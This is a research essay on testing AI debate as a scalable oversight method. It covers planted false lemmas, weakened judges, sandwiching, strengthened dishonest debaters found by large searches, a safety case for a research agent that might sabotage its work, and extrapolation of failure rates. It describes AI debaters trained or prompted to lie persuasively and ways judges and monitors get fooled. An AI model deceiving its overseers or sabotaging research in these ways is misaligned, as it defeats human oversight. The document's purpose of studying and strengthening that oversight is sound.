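Experimenters could also repeat the private search at several argument lengths, with the same amount of computation at each, to measure how the honest debater's success falls as arguments get longer. Suppose each argument has one false lemma and the debater can check 30 lemmas thoroughly. If it has no idea where to look, it will find the flaw every time in arguments with 10 or 30 lemmas, 30% of the time with 100, and 10% with 300. If it can dismiss nine lemmas in ten at a glance, it will still find the flaw among 300, because only 30 will be left to check. With 40 arguments at each length, a measured rate of 30% would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, small enough to distinguish these two cases.

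The experimenters should compare this with the original search, in which the computation grew with the length of the argument. If the larger allowance lets the debater succeed again, only the argument's length was hiding the flaw, and a developer could solve the problem by providing enough computation for a complete check. If it does not, the lemmas themselves are harder to check than to write, which is a more serious problem.

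A further test would show the debater the false lemma among only nine true ones. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) found in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* that models often write proofs containing faulty inferences that they reject when shown them alone. If the debater picked out the false lemma from the short list but not from the full argument, it would know enough to recognise the flaw but be unable to find it there.

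### Changing one step at a time

The true arguments allow two more measurements. The first is sensitivity, which Li and colleagues define as how easily errors in the subclaims could overturn the conclusion. The experimenters remove one lemma at a time and give an automatic prover a short, fixed time to derive the theorem from the rest. The limit is short because a prover might eventually prove a true theorem from scratch. If the prover fails for 95 of 100 lemmas, nearly every step is essential to the argument. The measure is rough because a better prover might find another proof.

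The second measurement shows how much the judge can conclude when nobody finds a flaw. The experimenters replace one lemma in a true argument with a false one and ask the debaters to find the false lemma. Suppose a judge initially gives an argument a 50% chance of containing an error. If debaters find 90% of planted errors and never raise false alarms, a search that finds nothing should lower that chance to about 9%. If they find only 10%, the chance should fall only to about 47%.

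Part of Barnes and Christiano's problem is that an honest debater cannot persuade the judge that a real flaw would have been found. A measured detection rate for planted errors could provide evidence for this claim. However, a planted error may be easier to find than one in an argument chosen because nobody could agree where its flaw was. The measured rate is therefore probably too high for the arguments that matter most, and the experimenters should compare it with the results of the private search on the false arguments.

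Mathematics also suits obfuscation unusually well, because one false lemma can ruin a whole proof. A positive result would show that current models can produce irrefutable arguments when an experimenter asks for them and selects the best, but not how often they could do so in medicine or social science, where several independent findings may support the same conclusion. For those subjects, long debates between people remain the more relevant test, even though finding the flaw afterwards takes far more work.

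## Ways to imitate a large gap in ability before it exists

Debate is meant for AI systems that reason far better than any judge, but researchers don't have such systems to test yet. The judges in the mathematics protocol would have mathematics degrees, so they could probably follow much of what today's models write. To imitate a larger gap, researchers have to weaken the judge, strengthen the dishonest debater, or both.

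According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, the core difficulty is designing a study that simulates the future gap. Hiding a text from the judge does not weaken the judge's reasoning. Using a weaker model as the judge does, but its reasoning may be so poor that its verdicts are mostly noise, and it may not resemble a person facing a superhuman system. Choosing the task is also hard, because it must be complex enough that ordinary human feedback does not already work well, yet simple enough for debate training to get started with current models.

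Each stand-in reproduces only part of the gap:

| Stand-in | What it reproduces | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Text hidden from the judge | Facts that the judge can learn only from the debaters | Reasoning that the judge couldn't follow even with the text |
| Smaller model as judge | Weaker reasoning and less knowledge | The particular strengths and weaknesses of people |
| Judge short of time | Work too long to check in full | Ideas that the judge couldn't grasp in any amount of time |
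| Judge without a tool | Steps that only the debaters can carry out reliably | Better judgement about which steps to take |
| Non-expert judge, with an expert to check the result | A broad difference in knowledge and skill | Mistakes that experts make too |

Kenton and colleagues argued in 2024 that the gap should ideally come from several abilities at once. An experimenter could combine rows of the table, for example by giving a non-expert an hour to judge work that took the debaters the equivalent of a month.

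### When the judge is too weak to learn anything

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tested two small judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, on expert-level questions. They used 620 cases in which two stronger models had given different answers and exactly one was right. On average, the judges got 19.6% right without help and 49.2% after a debate.

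That improvement is less impressive than it looks, because a judge who tossed a coin between the two proposed answers would have been right 50% of the time. Always choosing the more accurate debater's answer would have given 64.6%. A judge who read the two models' separate arguments, with no exchange between them, was right 57.0% of the time.

The average also combines very different results across question sets. With the same pair of debaters, GPT-4o-mini as judge was right 69.2% of the time on one set of science questions and 32.6% on the hardest set. The dishonest debater may have misled it there, or it may have been unable to use anyone's argument. Only the first would be much evidence of danger to a competent person. An experimenter could distinguish the two by showing the judge a clear, correct explanation with no opponent. If the judge still chose the wrong answer, it would be too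 weak for the experiment.

### Less time and fewer tools

Experimenters can imitate a gap in ability by limiting a human judge's time. The judge has the same biases and reasoning ability as before, but can't check everything. The experimenter can also let the same person return to the question for several days and use the later verdict as a reference. This imitates the problem of reviewing more work than anyone has time to read, but an argument the judge could understand with a few more days is not beyond human understanding.

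Taking away tools works similarly. An experimenter can also return part of what the judge lacks and measure how much that helps. In a small 2026 experiment, a researcher did this with three fictional continents. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a one-page description of each, including its politics and history. The researcher then generated 106 questions that required combining several facts, each with a correct answer and a plausible wrong one.

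Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, both able to read the description, argued for three rounds. The judge, either the same model or the much smaller Llama 3 8B, couldn't read it. The judge could ask another model a limited number of questions about whether the description supported a debater's statement, and that model answered yes, no or "not addressed".

| Questions allowed | Dishonest debater wins, 70B judge | Dishonest debater wins, 8B judge |
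|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | Not tested |

A few checks made both judges worse. The researcher read the debates in which checking had turned a right verdict into a wrong one. In about 60% of these cases with the larger judge, the checking model had rejected a true or nearly true statement by the honest debater. For example, the judge asked whether a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text recorded the payment but didn't say whether anyone had disputed it, and the checking model answered "no" instead of "not addressed".

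About 80% of the cases with the smaller judge had a different cause. The judge checked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, then accepted that debater's conclusion.

The larger judge was right 98% of the time without checks, so always following a check that is right 90% of the time would lower its accuracy to 90%. A better checking model could reduce the errors caused by following wrong checks. People, like the judge, may also trust a speaker more after confirming one harmless fact.

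The figures for zero to five questions each come from 318 debates, with three debates per question, so they are less certain than figures from 318 independent questions. The perfect score with 20 questions comes from only 39 debates and is compatible with a true failure rate of about 7%. The high accuracy without any checks suggests that the liars were not very good. The experiment shows that giving a judge more information can make the judge less accurate, but because of these limits it doesn't show that checking generally harms debate.

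### Non-experts checked against experts

*Sandwiching* places a model between non-experts and experts. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes a non-expert who has to supervise the model but can't do the task or check the model's work without help, a model that can do the task but may not do what the non-expert wants, and an expert who can reliably evaluate the result. The experimenter compares what the non-expert achieves with what expert supervision would have achieved.

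One way to express the comparison is as the share of the gap that the method closes:

(non-expert's accuracy with debate − accuracy alone) / (expert's accuracy − non-expert's accuracy alone)

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, the human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. If experts would have been right every time, that rise is about 28% of the gap between the judges' starting accuracy and the experts' accuracy.

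Other attempts to help non-experts have done less well. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of people judging a model's answers. The second recruited more committed participants and let them search the internet freely. In both studies, people with a structured method of assistance did no better overall than people who simply consulted the model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* also describes mostly negative findings from a 2024 project by Rein in which models debated about code before judges with no coding experience.

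The model in the two studies of confirmation bias was already highly accurate, so it was hard for anyone to do better than simply trust it. A sandwiching experiment about debate needs a model that sometimes defends a falsehood well. The physics debates at OpenAI met this condition by using people as the dishonest debaters, and they used the puzzle book's answers in place of the expert's verdict.

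Sandwiching probably comes closest to the real situation, because the judge is a person who lacks many kinds of skill at once. But it can't reveal a mistake that the expert shares with the non-expert. It also requires an expert who can still evaluate the model's work, so it reproduces only gaps that exist between people.

### Scoring the reward for truth

Judges can be accurate simply because the models they trust are honest, as could happen under Jiang and colleagues' main proposal. It lets the models identify the source of their disagreement and change their answers, instead of making them defend fixed ones. The judges' accuracy rose to 62.1%, but when the two models agreed, the judge accepted their answer in 605 of 607 cases. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are generally trying to reason reliably, and they acknowledge that both methods are vulnerable to dishonest models.

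Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues proposed a score that measures how much more a judge rewards true answers than false ones. It would reveal a judge who believes whatever the models agree on, because such a judge rewards both kinds of answer equally.

Their arithmetic experiment, where only the debaters had a calculator, used this score to compare debate with consultancy and two simpler methods. GPT-4o-mini judged 100 problems. In one simpler method, the judge rated a single argument without replying to it, as in ordinary human feedback. In the other, the judge answered alone, and a model would have received the highest reward by repeating whatever the judge already believed. Debate rewarded truth the most. Consultancy did worse than having the judge answer alone, perhaps because the conversation gave the consultant more chances to mislead the judge.

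They also found that debate rewarded truth more when the debaters were more persuasive, and suggested that debate might therefore keep working as models improve. This trend is weaker evidence than it seems. When two copies of a model speak at the same time, the judge's probabilities for the two sides add up to 1. The scores for persuasiveness and truth then come from the same number, so arithmetic alone may explain the correlation. The models are also obsolete now, and a calculator is a very small advantage compared with a superhuman debater's.

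### Making the dishonest debater stronger

Experimenters can also leave the judge unchanged and give the dishonest debater advantages it wouldn't normally have. Because they know the correct answer, they can have the debater argue for a false answer hundreds of times in front of copies of the judge and keep the most successful attempt. If a lie wins in 0.5% of attempts, there is an 8% chance that at least one of 16 attempts wins and a 99% chance that at least one of 1,000 does. Khan and colleagues selected from at most 16 arguments, so a much larger search could reveal lies that they would usually have missed.

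Some of the liar's attempts will win by luck. If the judge makes a random error on 5% of readings, about five in 100 attempts will win even if none contains a good lie. New judges should therefore read the selected debates before anyone counts them as failures. A second version of the test should give the honest debater as many attempts as the liar. This is closer to a debate between two superhuman systems, while strengthening only the liar gives a worst case.

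Training against the judge could teach the model lies that selection would never find. In 2026, Google DeepMind's team instructed its debaters to lie, but the proposer went back to giving correct answers because that was an easier way to win. An experimenter with an answer key can prevent this by assigning a false answer every time and rewarding the debater only when the judge accepts it.

Training a debater against human judges would take far too many verdicts, so it would have to train against a model that predicts human verdicts. The debater might then learn tricks that work only on the model. People would have to judge the final debates, and if the tricks didn't fool them, that would show only that these particular tricks don't transfer from the model to people.

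### What a failed search shows

If the search finds no winning lie, the judge may be hard to fool or the search may have been poor. The same problem arises when developers test whether a model has dangerous abilities. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* points out that there is always some way to improve a model's performance, so testers have no clear stopping point. It cites work by Glazunov and Brand, who improved performance on a cybersecurity test up to 20-fold with methods such as giving the model tools and letting it reason step by step.

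Experimenters can measure how thoroughly a search finds a judge's weaknesses by planting some. They could train a model judge to accept any argument that uses a particular false lemma, for example, and then run the search without revealing this weakness. They would repeat this with weaknesses that affect one in ten, one in 100 and one in 1,000 of the debater's normal arguments. If the search found the first two but missed the third, finding no weaknesses in an ordinary judge would rule out only fairly common ones.

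Researchers should also report how the liar's success rate changes as the search grows. If the rate is still rising after 10,000 attempts, the search stopped too early. If it has levelled off, a more capable model may still have ideas that this debater lacks, so the search needs a planted weakness as well as many attempts.

### What a safety case would need

A *safety case* sets out the reasoning and evidence for believing that people can safely use a system in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues sketched one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by producing false results. The agent works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre. Their argument has four main claims:

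1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as possible.
2. An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the share of wrong answers low while the agent is in use.
4. Errors at that rate cannot cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

Experiments with strengthened debaters would mostly test the first claim. Buhl and colleagues want evidence that the agent has not avoided winning strategies during training. They suggest keeping one debater, Alice, unchanged while training Bob further against her. If Alice's reward hardly falls, they would count this as evidence that she had not been avoiding winning strategies. But her reward could also hold steady because Bob did not train well enough to find what she missed. Buhl and colleagues also suggest sampling many answers from a trusted model to estimate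 how much a model could gain by exploring more.

Experiments with weakened judges are relevant to the second claim. The developer would have to show that people's systematic errors are limited, perhaps through trial debates on questions with known answers. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how low the error rate has to be, and that results from mathematics may not apply to questions that can't be checked. They expect random errors to cancel out in training, but Lechner and colleagues' theorem about wrong verdicts is a reason to test this.

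Relying only on confident judges wouldn't be enough at present. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, judges who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right only 75% of the time and gave only 27.6% of the verdicts.

The fourth claim shows why the exact error rate matters. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions before a reset, and sabotage requires at least five bad ones. If each action independently has a 0.1% chance of being bad, the chance of five or more bad actions is about 0.4%. At a 1% error rate, that chance rises to about 97%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%, a developer would have to check 2,995 actions and find no bad ones. Even that would not be enough if the agent could choose when to make its errors.

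Buhl and colleagues say the argument as a whole is not strong with current techniques. But they assume a system that is only slightly superhuman, so the experiments wouldn't have to predict what happens when the gap in ability is enormous.

### Plotting failure against the gap

To make such a prediction, researchers could plot how often the strengthened dishonest debater wins at each size of gap. They first need a measure of the gap. If the debater solves a share d of the tasks alone and the judge solves a share j, one option is

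400 × log₁₀ [ (d / (1 − d)) / (j / (1 − j)) ]

which puts the gap on a scale like that of chess ratings. For example, if the debater solves 60% of the tasks and the judge solves 10%, the gap is about 450 points. The formula gives no usable number when the judge can solve none of the tasks, so the set has to include some easy ones.

The size of the gap alone may not predict failure. A weak judge facing an average debater may do worse than a strong judge facing an excellent one, even if both gaps are 400 points. Researchers should therefore vary the judge and the debater separately. Jiang and colleagues' cooperative method beat debate by 6.3 points with their weakest judges but lost by 3.7 and 2.8 points with stronger ones, although the debaters were the same. An experiment with only one judge would not have shown this reversal.

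The shape of the curve relating ability to debate performance is also uncertain. In the model by Engels and colleagues, performance at a game rises with ability only between a lower and an upper limit, and AI systems playing a simple counting game roughly followed this pattern. The AI systems available for debate experiments may cover only one part of the curve. Engels and colleagues also produced the dishonest behaviour by prompting, so their results may not show where a system trained to lie would start to improve.

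Suppose the liar wins 2% of debates at a gap of 100 points, 3% at 200 and 4.5% at 300. A straight line fitted to these figures predicts about 11% at 800 points. If the liar's win rate instead grows by half with every 100 points, the prediction is about 34%. Running 1,000 debates at each of the three gaps wouldn't be enough to distinguish the two patterns. At 500 points, the straight line predicts about 7% and the faster growth predicts about 10%, so another 1,000 debates there would usually show which was closer.

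Researchers can test an extrapolation by predicting the result at the largest gap they can create, then measuring it. The extrapolation would be more credible if hidden text, time limits and non-expert judges all gave similar curves, and if the search for lies was as thorough at large gaps as at small ones. Researchers would also need a reason to expect the pattern to continue, such as evidence that honest debaters get better at exposing each trick as fast as dishonest ones get better at using it. Without such a reason, they could not rule out that at a slightly larger gap than the last one measured, a debater would start winning with a kind of argument that no weaker debater could write.

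Extrapolating a short distance is safer, and researchers can repeat the measurement whenever a stronger model appears. Human judges suit these repeated measurements because their abilities change slowly. If new groups of similar people judge the same kinds of task each year, most of the change in the results should come from the debaters.
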